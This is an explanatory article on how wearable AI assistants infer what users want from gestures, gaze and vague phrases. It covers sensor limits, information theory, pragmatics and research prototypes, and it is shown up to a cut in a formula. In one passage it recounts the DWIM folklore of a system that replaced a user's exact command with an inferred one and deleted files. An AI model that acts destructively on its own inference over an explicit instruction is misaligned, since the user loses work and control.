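# How AI Assistants Act on Glances, Gestures and Unstated Wishes, and How Such Actions Are Checked

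## What a low-bandwidth instruction is

A low-bandwidth instruction is a signal that carries far less information than a machine needs to identify the action the user wants. A glance, a pinch of two fingers or a phrase such as "handle this" can be one. These instructions matter more now that AI assistants run on glasses, wristbands and watches, where typing is awkward and speaking aloud is often unwelcome. Many of these assistants are also agents, programs that can take actions such as sending an email or buying a product, rather than only reply as a chatbot would. When an assistant receives a low-bandwidth instruction, it has to infer the rest of what the user wants and act on that inference.

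A person wearing smart glasses looks at a paper electricity bill on the kitchen table and pinches thumb and index finger together. The person may want the assistant to pay the bill, photograph it for the files, set a reminder for the day before it is due, or read it aloud because the print is too small. A written instruction might have been "Pay the electricity company $84.20 from the joint account on the 14th." That sentence specifies both the action and what programmers call its arguments, the details that determine what an action does. Here they are the recipient, the amount, the account and the date. The glance picks out the bill and the pinch suggests that the person wants something done with it, but neither specifies the action. The bill supplies a recipient and a sum due, but not the account to use, the day to pay, or whether the person means to pay the whole sum.

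Choosing among *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits of information, so a wristband that distinguishes eight gestures delivers at most three bits with each. If the household has three accounts, the payment could go out on any of the next thirty days, and the person might pay in full or pay an instalment, there are 3 × 30 × 2 = 180 possible payments. Singling out one takes about 7.5 bits, more than one gesture can deliver, and that is not counting the photograph, the reminder or the reading aloud. The assistant's task is possible only because the options are far from equally likely in practice, since most people pay most bills in full and from the same account.

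### Stated and inferred wishes

A *candidate* is a wish that the assistant considers possible and assigns a probability. Its *prior* is the probability it has before the assistant takes the signal into account, which may come from the person's habits, the context or what other users have done. If this person has paid nine of the last ten paper bills within a minute of opening them, paying might start at 0.7, with the other three candidates sharing the remaining 0.3. Another person might make the same glance and pinch but have poor sight and a bank that pays every bill automatically, and for them reading aloud might start highest.

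An instruction is *underspecified* when it leaves more than one action open even in context. A short instruction is not necessarily underspecified. If someone who has one account and always pays the full sum at once says "Pay this" about a bill, the assistant has very little to guess.

The *stated wish* is what the person expressed, in words or by a signal with an agreed meaning, and the *inferred wish* is what the assistant concludes the person wants beyond that. A gesture can state a wish or leave the assistant to infer one. On the Meta Ray-Ban Display, a pair of glasses with a small screen in one lens and a wristband for control, tapping the index finger on the thumb means "select", according to Ray-Ban. Tapping the middle finger on the thumb means "go back", and a double tap of the thumb on the side of the index finger starts the assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice*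 (2026) explains that a gesture's effect depends on the connected device and the product experience the wearer is controlling. Suppose the wearer is looking at a bill, and the lens shows a card offering to pay $84.20 from the joint account today. Pinching the index finger and thumb then states a wish, including the amount, account and date, because "select" has an agreed meaning and the wearer can read the offer. If the lens is empty, the same pinch over the same bill states almost nothing, because the wearer sees no offer to select.

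The pinch over the bill with an empty lens is a brief but deliberate signal. The person means to instruct the assistant, but it is unclear what the instruction is. A phrase like "handle this" raises a somewhat different problem, because it makes sense only together with the scene. The camera can show what "this" refers to, but "handle" could mean nearly anything a person does with a bill. Even a more definite verb leaves details for the assistant to work out. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a wearer of an experimental smart-glasses agent who looked at a hotel's welcome sheet and said "save this hotel info". The agent extracted the WiFi password, the breakfast hours and the amenities, none of which the wearer had listed, and saved them as an entry that the wearer could retrieve later.

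Some behaviour isn't meant as an instruction at all. A person may look at a bill while thinking about dinner, and pinch their fingers together to pick up a crumb. The right conclusion may be that they want nothing from the assistant. An assistant that considers only whether to pay the bill, photograph it, set a reminder or read it aloud has already assumed that the person was addressing it. (How well sensors tell a deliberate pinch from a stray one is a separate matter.) The same uncertainty arises without any sensor. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's announcement of an agent called Muse, gives the example of a recipe video that a person saved on Instagram and that the agent can turn into a grocery list. People save recipes for many reasons besides planning to shop for the ingredients.

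### Two early systems

By the late 1960s, software was acting on guesses about what its users wanted. Warren Teitelman wrote "Do What I Mean", or DWIM, which became part of Interlisp, a programming environment for the language Lisp. When the system did not recognise a name, DWIM compared it with known names and could substitute a close match and carry on. It prompted the programmer to approve a correction in its cautious mode, but made most corrections without prompting in its trusting mode.

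The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, includes a story about a version of DWIM at the research centre Xerox PARC. A programmer typed a command to delete all backup files. There were none, so the system interpreted the command as one to delete all files, and it removed about half a dozen before the programmer stopped it. The story is folklore and may be exaggerated, but the type of error it describes is real. It differs from misreading a typo because the programmer had typed a complete command exactly as intended, and the system replaced it with an inferred one.

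Richard Bolt's "Put-that-there", which he described in 1980 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addressed a narrower problem. A user sat facing a wall-sized screen, wearing a wrist sensor that tracked where the arm was pointing, and moved coloured shapes about by speaking. The words "put that there" specified the action, and pointing identified the object and the place. The system had to infer what the user was referring to but not the user's purpose, because "put" had a fixed meaning. DWIM did something closer to the reverse, guessing from a complete text what its author had been trying to do. An assistant told to "handle this" over an electricity bill has to guess both what "this" refers to and what the user wants done.

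### Products in late 2026

Muse is the clearest example of an agent that a large company is moving from phones to devices worn on the body. Meta released it in the United States in September 2026 for phones and the web. It can book travel, fill out forms and buy things, and it keeps working after the person closes the app. Meta says it checks with the person before it sends an email or makes a purchase. It also makes unprompted suggestions based on details the person may have mentioned only once.

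*Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent* (Heaney, 2026) reports that wearers will start Muse by saying "Hey Muse" and making a request, after which it will work in the background and report when it has finished. Meta's examples include checking flight prices, logging meals and helping to buy a product that the wearer is looking at. At the end of September, Meta's official timing for the release was "in the coming months", though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spoken on stage of weeks. Muse came to watches in November. *Meta Extends Muse AI Agent to Smartwatches With Voice and Text Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that people can reach it from an Apple Watch or a Wear OS watch by voice call, text message or dictation, and lists bills among the things it can handle. On both the glasses and the watches, people make these requests in words.

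Silent instructions are also possible with a separate product, the Ray-Ban Display, which went on sale in the United States on 30 September 2025. Its $799 price includes the Neural Band, a wristband that reads the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles. The band processes these signals on the wrist and sends the glasses only events such as a "click" (Meta, 2025), so the glasses receive a click however hesitantly the wearer pinched.

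Wristbands can also carry higher-bandwidth instructions. In January 2026 Meta began letting some owners write messages with a fingertip on any surface while the band transcribed the movements. They could also choose from suggested responses based on the conversation (Jaloza, 2026, *CES 2026*). According to Android Central's *Meta's Neural Band just got cooler with neural handwriting for Ray-Ban Display*, Meta has since extended the handwriting to questions and requests for its assistant, again for early testers. Choosing a suggested response sends a whole sentence written by software, but it still counts as a stated wish as long as the wearer has read the sentence first.

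That safeguard needs a screen, and many glasses have none. In *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) list twelve representative products released up to June 2026, from Meta, Xiaomi, Huawei, Snap and several smaller makers. All twelve have microphones and touch controls, but six have no display, so an assistant on those six must present its candidates by sound or send the wearer to a phone. Yuan and colleagues also warn that more proactive assistance may save the wearer effort but can "act on uncertain intent".

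OpenAI may go further in the same direction. Its first device will be a screenless speaker that people can move around the home, according to a July Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026). The speaker may use cameras, sensors and personal data to become more proactive. OpenAI reportedly planned to unveil it in 2026 and sell it in 2027.

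The scene at the kitchen table goes slightly beyond what Meta has described for either of its products. Paying a bill with a glance and a pinch would combine Muse's ability to act in the world, which requires instructions in words, with the Neural Band's wordless control, which mostly selects what is already on the lens.

### VisionClaw

Liu and colleagues' VisionClaw system is the closest thing to a trial of such a combination. It sends sound and about one camera frame per second from a pair of Meta Ray-Ban glasses to Google's Gemini Live model. When the wearer asks for something that requires action, the model passes the task to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can browse the web, write emails and manage files. Speech carries more information than a pinch, but much of what the wearer says ("add this to my Amazon cart") is incomplete without the camera image.

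Twelve people tested VisionClaw in a laboratory. Each did four tasks under three conditions: with VisionClaw, with glasses that could see and answer but not act, and with a phone agent that could act but not see. The tasks were to turn a printed receipt into a note, draft an email to the author of a printed paper, look up a book from its cover and add it to a shopping cart if its review score exceeded 4.5, and control a smart light bulb. VisionClaw was 13–37% faster than the alternatives, and participants rated the tasks 7–46% less difficult with it.

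These figures somewhat overstate the camera's benefit. The pairwise tests found VisionClaw significantly faster only on the email and light bulb tasks, and only in comparison with the glasses that could not act. The phone agent was also faster than those glasses on the light bulb task. Most of the demonstrable time saving therefore comes from having an agent at all, and the evidence that an agent works faster when it can see the scene is weaker. Participants did complain that they had to say everything when using the phone. Success rates did not differ significantly (85.4% for VisionClaw, 89.6% for the phone agent and 97.9% for the glasses that left the work to the person), but VisionClaw succeeded only 58% of the time on the receipt task, mainly because it misread small print. A paper bill is similar to a receipt, and a wrong digit in the amount would matter more.

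The laboratory tests are also limited as evidence about inferred wishes, because the experimenters specified the tasks, down to the 4.5 threshold. The agent had to see and execute but seldom had to guess what anyone wanted. Real requests are less specific. In the example Liu and colleagues use to introduce the system, a shopper asks the agent to check a product's reviews and price and put it in the cart if they "look good", which leaves the agent to decide what counts as good.

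Looser requests of this sort appeared in the second study, in which four people wore the system in daily life during February and March 2026. They began 555 interactions by voice over 55 person-days. Of these, 30% were for looking things up, 19% were for shopping, and the rest were for saving, communicating, recalling and controlling devices. Each spoken command set off 3.2 tool operations on average, and one set off 27. Liu and colleagues describe the change as a move from discrete commands to "continuous, context-driven engagement". The wearers named an outcome, often in passing while walking or brushing their teeth, and left the steps to the agent. One wearer had not planned to record a casual conversation, but saw its value once it was under way and told the system to save it. The system could do this because the microphone had been on from the start.

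The wearers did not trust the system with purchases or with emails to important contacts, and they still checked those on a screen. They often could not tell whether a task was running or had silently failed, and one compared giving it a command to a lottery. The wearers were also four of the system's own authors, who knew it well and had good reason to be patient with it. Their logs are good evidence that such delegation is possible and of the forms it takes, but poor evidence of how often a stranger to the system would delegate or put up with the failures. The system also acted only when someone spoke to it. The VisionClaw paper proposes that the next study look at agents that act unasked, such as one that recognises a grocery shop and brings up the shopping list.

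### From the signal to the question of blame

Suppose the pinch at the kitchen table leads to a payment. The *signal* is the gesture, which the wristband registers while the camera has the bill in view. The assistant *infers* the most likely candidate from the signal and what it knows about the person. It must then *decide* whether that candidate is likely enough to go ahead or whether to ask first. Before money moves, a *check* outside the assistant's own reasoning can compare the recipient and the amount with what the person has permitted. The *act* is the payment of $84.20 from the joint account. A *record* of the payment can show which parts came from the person, which came from the printed bill or stored data, and which were guesses. If the person only wanted a photograph, *responsibility* concerns who has to make good the mistake.

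## What glances, gestures and muscle signals can convey

When the person at the kitchen table looks at the bill and pinches, the sensors produce streams of numbers, such as the position of a pupil in a video frame or the voltage on the skin of the wrist. Software has to turn these into discrete events, such as "looked at the bill" or "pinched", before the assistant can use them. The speed and reliability of that conversion limit what the assistant can learn from a signal.

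### Gaze

Most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film it. Software finds the outline of the pupil and the reflection of the light on the cornea, and computes the line of gaze from their relative positions. *What You Look at Is What You Get* (Jacob, 1990) described a tracker of this type at the US Naval Research Laboratory that reported a position sixty times a second. The raw positions are too erratic to use directly. Eyes move in sudden jumps, and between jumps they fixate, staying roughly still for 200 to 600 milliseconds with a slight tremble. Jacob's software detected these fixations, ignored blinks of up to 200 milliseconds, and passed on only the start, position and end of each fixation. It reduced three seconds of jumpy readings to about six fixations, which matched the user's impression of having looked at a few points.

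The fovea, the part of the retina that sees sharply, covers about one degree of the visual field. A person can see an object clearly anywhere within that degree, so a tracker cannot usefully locate attention more precisely. Jacob's equipment easily achieved two degrees. In *Eye Gaze as a Signal for Conveying User Attention in Contextual AI Systems*, Wilson, Mansour and colleagues (2025) report a median error of 1.5° for Meta's Project Aria research glasses. At a reading distance of 60 centimetres, 1.5° is about 1.6 centimetres. That is accurate enough to distinguish the bill from the mug beside it, but not the amount due from the lines above and below if the printed lines are half a centimetre apart.

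Gaze identifies small or distant objects less reliably. Wilson and colleagues analysed about three hours of recordings of people doing household tasks in a furnished apartment, and calculated how large the surrounding objects appeared from where each person stood. They concluded that glasses accurate to within 3° in daily wear would reliably identify most objects within a metre and nearly all objects the person was handling, but would miss roughly half of those between one and two metres away. An assistant can therefore tell much more reliably that someone is looking at a bill in their hand than at one on the far side of the kitchen.

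All this requires an eye tracker, which the Ray-Ban Display does not have. Its camera faces outward, so a "glance" at the bill means only that the bill is somewhere in the picture. Wilson and colleagues also tested whether a model could tell what the wearer was looking at from the picture alone. They gave 919 frames from the recordings to Llama 3.2 90B, which accepts images as well as text, and asked it to choose from a list of the visible objects. It was right 10.3% of the time. Adding the wearer's six previous fixations raised this to 24.8%, though naming whatever the wearer had looked at last was also effective. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably do better, but the frame would still contain no direct evidence of which object the wearer was looking at.

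### The Midas touch

People seldom look at things to communicate, so an interface that treats looking as choosing will trigger constantly. Jacob called this the "Midas touch" problem. He wrote that users at first enjoy looking at what they want and having it happen, but before long "you cannot look anywhere without issuing a command". Someone who makes six fixations in three seconds would make 7,200 an hour at that rate, so a system that mistook one in a thousand for a command would do something unwanted about seven times an hour.

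Jacob thought it impossible in general to tell a meaningful look from a meaningless one, and he tried remedies for specific situations. One was *dwell time*, which counts a look as a choice only if it lasts longer than a set interval. Ordinary fixations last up to 600 milliseconds, so the interval must be longer than that to prevent most false triggers. Eye-typing systems have used about 750 milliseconds, but most users find it uncomfortable to hold their gaze that long. Jacob found no case in which a dwell of more than three-quarters of a second was useful by itself. It removed the speed that made gaze attractive, and it led users to suspect that the system had crashed.

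Dwells of 150 to 250 milliseconds worked very well in Jacob's tests, and users hardly noticed the delay. But most fixations last longer than that, so these dwells trigger on almost everything a person looks at. Jacob therefore used them only where a wrong choice was easy to correct. In one test, looking at a ship on a map showed its details in a side window, and looking at another ship replaced them.

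For choices that were harder to undo, Jacob also required a button press, because people often look at something without meaning to choose it but rarely press a button by accident at the same moment. He rejected blinking as the confirming signal because users would have had to think about when they blinked. Apple's Vision Pro headset works similarly, in that the wearer looks at an item and pinches to select it. This requires a free hand, and if the wearer's eyes have moved to another item by the time the fingers meet, the system may select the wrong one.

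A confirming signal also leaves more undecided for an assistant than it did for Jacob's map. Once the user had chosen a ship, the map could only show its details. When a user pinches over a paper bill, the assistant still has to determine whether to pay it or photograph it.

### Muscle signals at the wrist

Muscles produce small voltages when the nervous system activates them, and surface electromyography measures these voltages through electrodes on the skin. It works in poor light, when something hides the hand, and when the movement is too small for a camera to see. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (*Nature*, 2025) describes a research wristband that Kaifosh, Reardon and their colleagues built at Meta. The wristband has 16 channels that each sample the voltage 2,000 times a second. A neural network converts the samples into a running probability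 for each gesture, and software uses these probabilities to report gestures as events.

The same pinch produces different voltages in different people, and even in the same person after they take the band off and put it back on. These differences were often as large as the differences between two gestures, and a network trained on one person worked badly on others. Kaifosh and Reardon addressed this by training on data from thousands of people, so that a new wearer could use the band without calibrating it.

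Twenty-four people with no real experience of such a band then tried it. They moved around a grid on a screen with thumb swipes, and tapped the thumb or held a pinch when prompted. The median participant completed 0.88 gestures a second, compared with 1.45 for a separate group using a Nintendo game controller. The band registered the correct gesture between 89% and 95% of the time, depending on the gesture. Some errors were the participants' own, since people using the controller also made wrong moves. But a supervisor coached some participants when they struggled, which probably improved the results.

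The band was least accurate at recognizing an index finger held against the thumb. It identified this gesture correctly 89% of the time and mistook it for the same hold with the middle finger 5.7% of the time. On the Ray-Ban Display, taps of the same two fingers mean "select" and "go back", so a similar confusion would turn acceptance into refusal, or the reverse. The display's Neural Band is a different device from the one tested and reads quick taps instead of holds, so its error rates may well differ.

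These percentages measure only what happened after a prompt to make a gesture, so they don't show how often a band reports a pinch when the wearer is picking up a crumb. That rate could matter more over a whole day, because most finger movements aren't meant as computer input.

Kaifosh and Reardon also had 20 people write with their fingers held together as if around a pen. The median speed was 20.9 words a minute, compared with about 36 on a phone keyboard. Training the network further on 20 minutes of one person's writing reduced its errors for that person by 16%, but usually made it less accurate for other people. At the median speed, writing "Pay the electricity company $84.20 from the joint account on the 14th" would take about 34 seconds. A pinch takes about a second, which is a good reason to let the user pinch and have the assistant work out the rest.

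### Pointing, nods and silent speech

A camera on the glasses can follow the hand itself. Software estimates the positions of the finger joints in each frame, recognises a gesture when the joints hold or pass through a known pose, and can extend a line from a pointing finger until it meets an object. Unlike a wristband, the camera has to see the hand, so poor light and hidden fingers are a problem. The same error in angle also causes a larger miss when the object is further away. A finger that is 3° off misses by about 3 centimetres at 60 centimetres and by 10 centimetres at two metres. Pointing is much more conspicuous than gaze, but it suffers much less from the Midas touch problem, because people rarely extend a finger towards something without meaning to indicate it.

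An inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, is enough to detect head movements. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 papers, lists inertial sensors among those that designers build into the frames. A nod appears in the data as the head tilting down and up, usually within a second or so, and a shake as a similar movement from side to side. Apple's AirPods already let users respond to an announced call with a nod or a shake. The choice between the two conveys at most one bit, so they are useful mainly for answering yes-or-no questions. People also nod while listening to each other, so a system that accepted nods at any time would also have a Midas touch problem, mistaking ordinary nods for answers.

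*Silent speech* means forming words without voicing them. AlterEgo, a headset that MIT Media Lab researchers described in 2018, read muscle signals from the face and jaw. After each user had trained it, it reached a median word accuracy of 92% on a small vocabulary. EchoSpeech, a pair of glasses that Cornell University researchers presented in 2023, used tiny speakers to bounce inaudible sound off the wearer's moving face and microphones to pick up the echoes. It recognised 31 commands with a word error rate of 4.5% in a study of 12 people. A small vocabulary limits conversation, but it can convey much more than a pinch. Someone who looks at the bill and silently mouths "pay" has stated the action, so the assistant only has to work out the amount, the account and the date.

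### How much one signal can carry

Suppose an assistant can distinguish *M* signals and the person has *N* equally likely wishes, where *N* is larger than *M*. Without context, the assistant does best by assigning one wish to each signal, because choosing at random between several would not make it right more often. It can then recognise at most *M* wishes, each of which occurs 1/*N* of the time, so it is right at most *M*/*N* of the time. With eight signals and sixteen wishes, that limit is 50%. It holds even if the sensor never makes a mistake and the person has memorised which gesture stands for which wish. With eight gestures and the 180 possible payments in the kitchen example, the limit is 4.4%.

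Longer sequences raise the limit. Three gestures in a row from a set of eight give 512 combinations, enough for every payment. But the wearer would have to learn 180 codes, and each would take about three and a half seconds at the speed of Meta's test. If a single gesture registers correctly 93% of the time, all three register correctly only about 80% of the time. Context, which makes some wishes much more likely than others, is usually easier to use.

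The *M*/*N* limit does not account for sensor errors. Researchers who work on brain–computer interfaces, which face the same problem, include them with a formula that they usually credit to Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues (2002), in *Brain–computer interfaces for communication and control*:

*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

Here *N* is the number of options the person can select from, *P* is the probability that the system registers the intended one, and *B* is the number of bits each selection conveys. Without errors, each selection would convey log₂ *N* bits. The other terms in the formula are negative and account for the possibility that the system registered the wrong option, in which case any of the other *N* − 1 may have been intended. For four options at 90% accuracy, log₂ 4 is 2, 0.9 log₂ 0.9 is about −0.14, and 0.1 log₂(0.1/3) is about −0.49,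 which leaves 1.37 bits, almost a third less than without errors. At 25% accuracy, which is what guessing would achieve, the result is zero.

Adding gestures can therefore reduce the information conveyed. Eight options at 80% accuracy convey 1.72 bits, while four options at 99% accuracy convey 1.90 bits. *Brain computer interface (BCI) operation optimizing information transfer rates* tested this trade-off by varying the number of targets and the time users had to reach them.

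The test of Meta's wristband used seven gestures, with an average accuracy of about 93%. By the formula, each gesture conveys about 2.3 bits, which gives roughly 120 bits a minute at the median speed. Kaifosh and Reardon estimate that the handwriting conveys 528 bits a minute, more than four times as much. Each of EchoSpeech's 31 commands conveys about 4.5 bits at an accuracy of 95.5%.

Such figures are approximate because, according to *An Efficient Frequency Recognition Method Based on Likelihood Ratio Test*, the formula holds only when all options are equally likely, accuracy is the same for each, and errors are spread evenly across the other options. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* warns that results can be unexpected when these assumptions fail. They fail for the wristband, which mistook an index-finger hold for a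 middle-finger hold far more often than for a swipe.

A more serious limitation for an assistant is that the formula measures how well the system can tell which signal the person made. Recognizing the signal identifies the wish only when each signal has an agreed meaning.

### Combining gaze, speech and the scene

Designers combine speech, which can name an action, with gaze or pointing, which can pick out its object, and a camera, which can capture what is printed on it. Wilson and colleagues describe two prototypes that use gaze to complete a question. GazeGPT crops the camera image around the point where the wearer is looking and sends the crop to a vision-language model. Its developers found this faster and more accurate than aiming with the head or holding up a device like a phone. G-VOILA, which works with a text-only language model, uses a map of where the wearer has looked to identify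 the object of interest, then adds information about that object to the wearer's question. For example, "How much does this use?" could become a question about the kettle the wearer was looking at. Wilson and colleagues report that G-VOILA handled ambiguous questions better and that participants felt more confident in it. In both prototypes, the wearer asks the question and gaze only identifies what it is about.

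*Egocentric Co-Pilot* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined speech, gaze, pointing and the scene on RayNeo smart glasses. A language model interprets the request and calls on separate tools to carry it out. If someone points and says "analyze this", the system finds the object by projecting a line from the hand through a 3D model of the scene, and it can ask a short question if several interpretations remain plausible. It completed 98.5% of simple tasks, such as looking up the calories in an apple or creating a reminder, without anyone stepping in.

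That figure is weak evidence for gaze or pointing, because Yang and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of either separately. A request about "this apple" needs no gaze if only one apple is in view. In a sample of failures, the most common causes were errors of perception and misunderstood intent, especially in poor light or when the wearer's head moved quickly. Some failures involved misreading a word like "this". Yang and colleagues also compared their system with commercial glasses, and it received a mean rating of 4.70 out of 5, close to the 4.92 for a human assistant. But only four people gave ratings, and they judged recordings rather than using the systems. The battery lasted about 20 minutes with the camera streaming continuously, so this hardware could not monitor for glances all day.

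G-VOILA and Egocentric Co-Pilot use gaze to find the object of a request. In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tried to use gaze to infer that a person needed help. Thirty-six people read short passages while wearing Aria glasses. Every half second, the system marked the reader's gaze as a red dot on the camera image, and GPT-4.1 recorded the word or object under the dot. After the reader finished, the model searched the full list for signs of difficulty, and a voice assistant used its conclusions to offer explanations. Each person also read a passage with a comparison assistant that predicted difficulties from the text alone.

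Readers remembered 96.3% of the facts they were tested on with the gaze-aware assistant and 88.9% without gaze. The difference was statistically significant but small, averaging about a fifth of a fact on a test of three facts per passage. Scores for defining terms and for deeper understanding did not improve significantly. The benefit was clearer in the conversations, where readers spoke an average of 57 words to the gaze-aware assistant and 83 to the other. They also rated the gaze-aware assistant's account of their difficulties as more accurate, at 5.5 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Gaze seems to have saved them some of the work of explaining where they were stuck. In a later side-by-side comparison, though, 13 of the 36 readers preferred the account based on the text alone. For the hardest passages, the two accounts received similar accuracy ratings, perhaps because both picked out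 the same difficult terms.

A better eye tracker would not fix the errors described in these accounts. The system often treated rereading as a sign of confusion, but one reader said the passages they had reread "were the parts I understood the best". Another skimmed a section because the topic was familiar, and the system inferred that they needed more help with it. A third was comparing two terms, and the system inferred that they wanted a definition of each. The tracker may have followed the readers' eyes correctly in all three cases. Danry and colleagues suggest that their prompt made matters worse, because it told the model to look for difficulties and so made it more likely to find them.

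The original plan was for the assistant to help while people were still reading. In pilot sessions, it often interrupted at bad moments and frustrated readers, even when it was right about what they had not understood.

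## How context supplies what was not said

*Pragmatics*, the study of how people use context to convey more than their words mean by themselves, explains how a listener can fill in the rest of a message. It applies much better to a wearer who pinches over a bill than to the readers in Danry and colleagues' experiment who went back over a passage. The wearer is telling the assistant something, however little, whereas the readers' eye movements were only evidence about them.

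### Messages and signs

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) distinguished natural from nonnatural senses of the verb "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles in the natural sense only if the patient has measles. Three rings of the bell on a bus can mean, in the nonnatural sense, that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and there are empty seats. On Grice's account, people mean something in the nonnatural sense when they intend to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

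Grice illustrated the last condition with a jealous husband. A photograph of his wife with another man would make him suspicious even if he came across it by accident, so showing it to him does not count as meaning something in the second sense. A drawing of the same scene works only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him rather than a doodle. Similarly, a policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving, but the wave works only if the driver understands what it is for.

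The pinch is like the wave, because closing two fingers affects the bill only because the assistant treats it as a message. A glance is more like the spots, since it shows that the bill has caught the wearer's attention whether or not the wearer wants anyone to notice. An assistant can learn something from the wearer's choice of a pinch over another available signal, but it can't reason this way about the glance, which the wearer did not choose as a signal.

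A person can turn a sign into a message, though. People frown without thinking, but they also frown on purpose to convey displeasure. A wearer who has learned that the glasses respond to long looks may stare at the bill to make them respond. Grice did not count some deliberate acts as messages, such as when a child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is. A wearer might similarly leave a bill in the camera's view. The behaviour may look identical in all these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a deep bow, which could be a mark of respect, a response to indigestion or a search for a contact lens.

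### Cooperation and indirect requests

Someone standing beside a stranded car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers "There is a garage round the corner." The answer suggests that the garage is open, because it would be pointless if the passer-by thought it was shut. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) calls a meaning conveyed this way an *implicature* and explains it by a *cooperative principle*, which holds that people generally contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Its more specific maxims are that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs, avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear and brief. A listener who assumes that the speaker is following these maxims can infer what the speaker must think for the remark to make sense.

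Grice regarded talking as one kind of purposive behaviour. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. The same reasoning can therefore apply to gestures as well as sentences. A cooperative wearer who only pinches to pay a bill must think that a pinch is enough, and so must expect the missing details to be obvious. That is a reason to assume the usual account and the full sum. Someone who wanted to pay a third of the bill from a savings account would hardly expect a pinch to convey it.

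Listeners also learn from what the speaker could have said but didn't. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who is applying for a philosophy job, and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher knows how good the pupil is at philosophy and knows that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

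Many requests also depend on this kind of reasoning. In *Indirect speech acts*, Searle (1979) discussed remarks such as "I want you to do it", which is a statement but is mainly meant as a request. "Can you reach the salt?" is literally a question. According to an abstract of the paper from the publisher John Benjamins, it works as a request because it concerns a condition that the request depends on, whether the listener can do it.

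On Searle's account, the listener first has to establish whether the speaker has a further purpose, then work out what it is. At the kitchen table, "That's due on the 14th" could be a request to pay the bill, a request for a reminder, or a remark to someone across the table. An assistant that skips the first step will treat every comment about a bill as an instruction.

### Withdrawing an implicature

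An implicature can be false while the speaker's words are true, so the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction. Grice called this *cancellation*. "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally suggests that the woman is not X's wife, but a speaker can add that she is. Similarly, "Pay the electricity bill" suggests the full sum, but the person can add "just half for now" without contradicting the instruction to pay. Adding "but don't pay anything" would contradict it. Context can have the same effect as an added clause. If the person has just complained that the account is nearly empty, the instruction suggests the full sum less strongly.

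If a person pinches their fingers over a bill while the lens shows nothing, they can later reject nearly everything the assistant inferred from the gesture, except that they signalled for something. Saying "No, I only wanted a photo" therefore corrects the assistant's inference and does not change an earlier instruction. The person has to say this before the assistant pays the bill, because correcting the inference does not reverse a payment.

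An implicature may also have no definite content. When several assumptions could explain what the speaker did, Grice thought the implicature was an open-ended list of them. A wearer who pinches may want the bill dealt with but not have decided between a photograph and a reminder. Asking afterwards may not reveal what the wearer meant. In his 1957 paper, Grice observed that people asked to explain an utterance sometimes give an answer that is "more like a decision" than a memory. His example was a philosopher explaining an obscure passage, and he considered such cases very unusual. They are probably more common with signals as ambiguous as a pinch.

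### Common ground

In Grice's account, a listener works out what a speaker left unsaid from the agreed meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context and background knowledge. The listener also relies on both people having all of these and knowing that they both do. Information shared in this way is called *common ground*.

Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, started from the simplest version of common ground, common belief. Something is common belief in a group if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Nobody can hold an endless series of thoughts, so Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, argued that people rely on a *shared basis*. In Clark's example, a father and son look at a conch shell on a beach. Each is aware of the scene, and can tell from it that the other is aware of it too and that there is a shell between them.

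Two people looking at a bill on a kitchen table meet all three conditions, but a wearer and an assistant may not. Even if the bill is in the camera's view, a wearer with no screen can't tell whether the camera has caught it or the software has read the amount. The strength of the basis also depends on the fact in question. Clark pointed out that looking at the shell together is excellent evidence that both people know it is there, but poor evidence that both know it is six years old. Similarly, a clear view of the bill gives the wearer good reason to think the assistant has registered a bill, but weaker reason to think it has read $84.20 correctly.

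The assistant may have a stored record showing that the person usually pays bills straight away. If the person doesn't know about the record, they cannot have counted on it when they chose a signal as brief as a pinch. The record is still evidence of what they want and belongs in the prior, but it isn't evidence that they expected the assistant to take the pinch as an instruction to pay.

Each party acts on its own belief about the common ground, and the two beliefs can differ. In Clark's example, a father thinks he and his son both take a shell for a snail shell, while the son thinks they both take it for a conch. Neither notices until the father asks about the snail shell and the son says "What snail shell?" Some events make such a mismatch unlikely. Stalnaker noted that when the lights go out in a room where two people are sitting, it immediately becomes common belief that the lights are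 out. A card on the lens showing the recipient and the amount could also make a mismatch unlikely, provided the wearer reads it.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, uses probabilities to describe reasoning about alternatives. The three-step version here follows *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), a study of language models. In this version, *w* stands for a wish and *s* for a signal.

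The *literal listener* considers only the agreed meaning of the signal and the prior:

*L*₀(*w* | *s*) ∝ ⟦*s*⟧(*w*) × *P*(*w*)

*P*(*w*) is the prior probability of the wish, and ⟦*s*⟧(*w*) is 1 if the signal can mean that wish and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

The *speaker* prefers signals that would lead the literal listener to the right wish:

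*S*₁(*s* | *w*) ∝ exp(α[log *L*₀(*w* | *s*) − *c*(*s*)])

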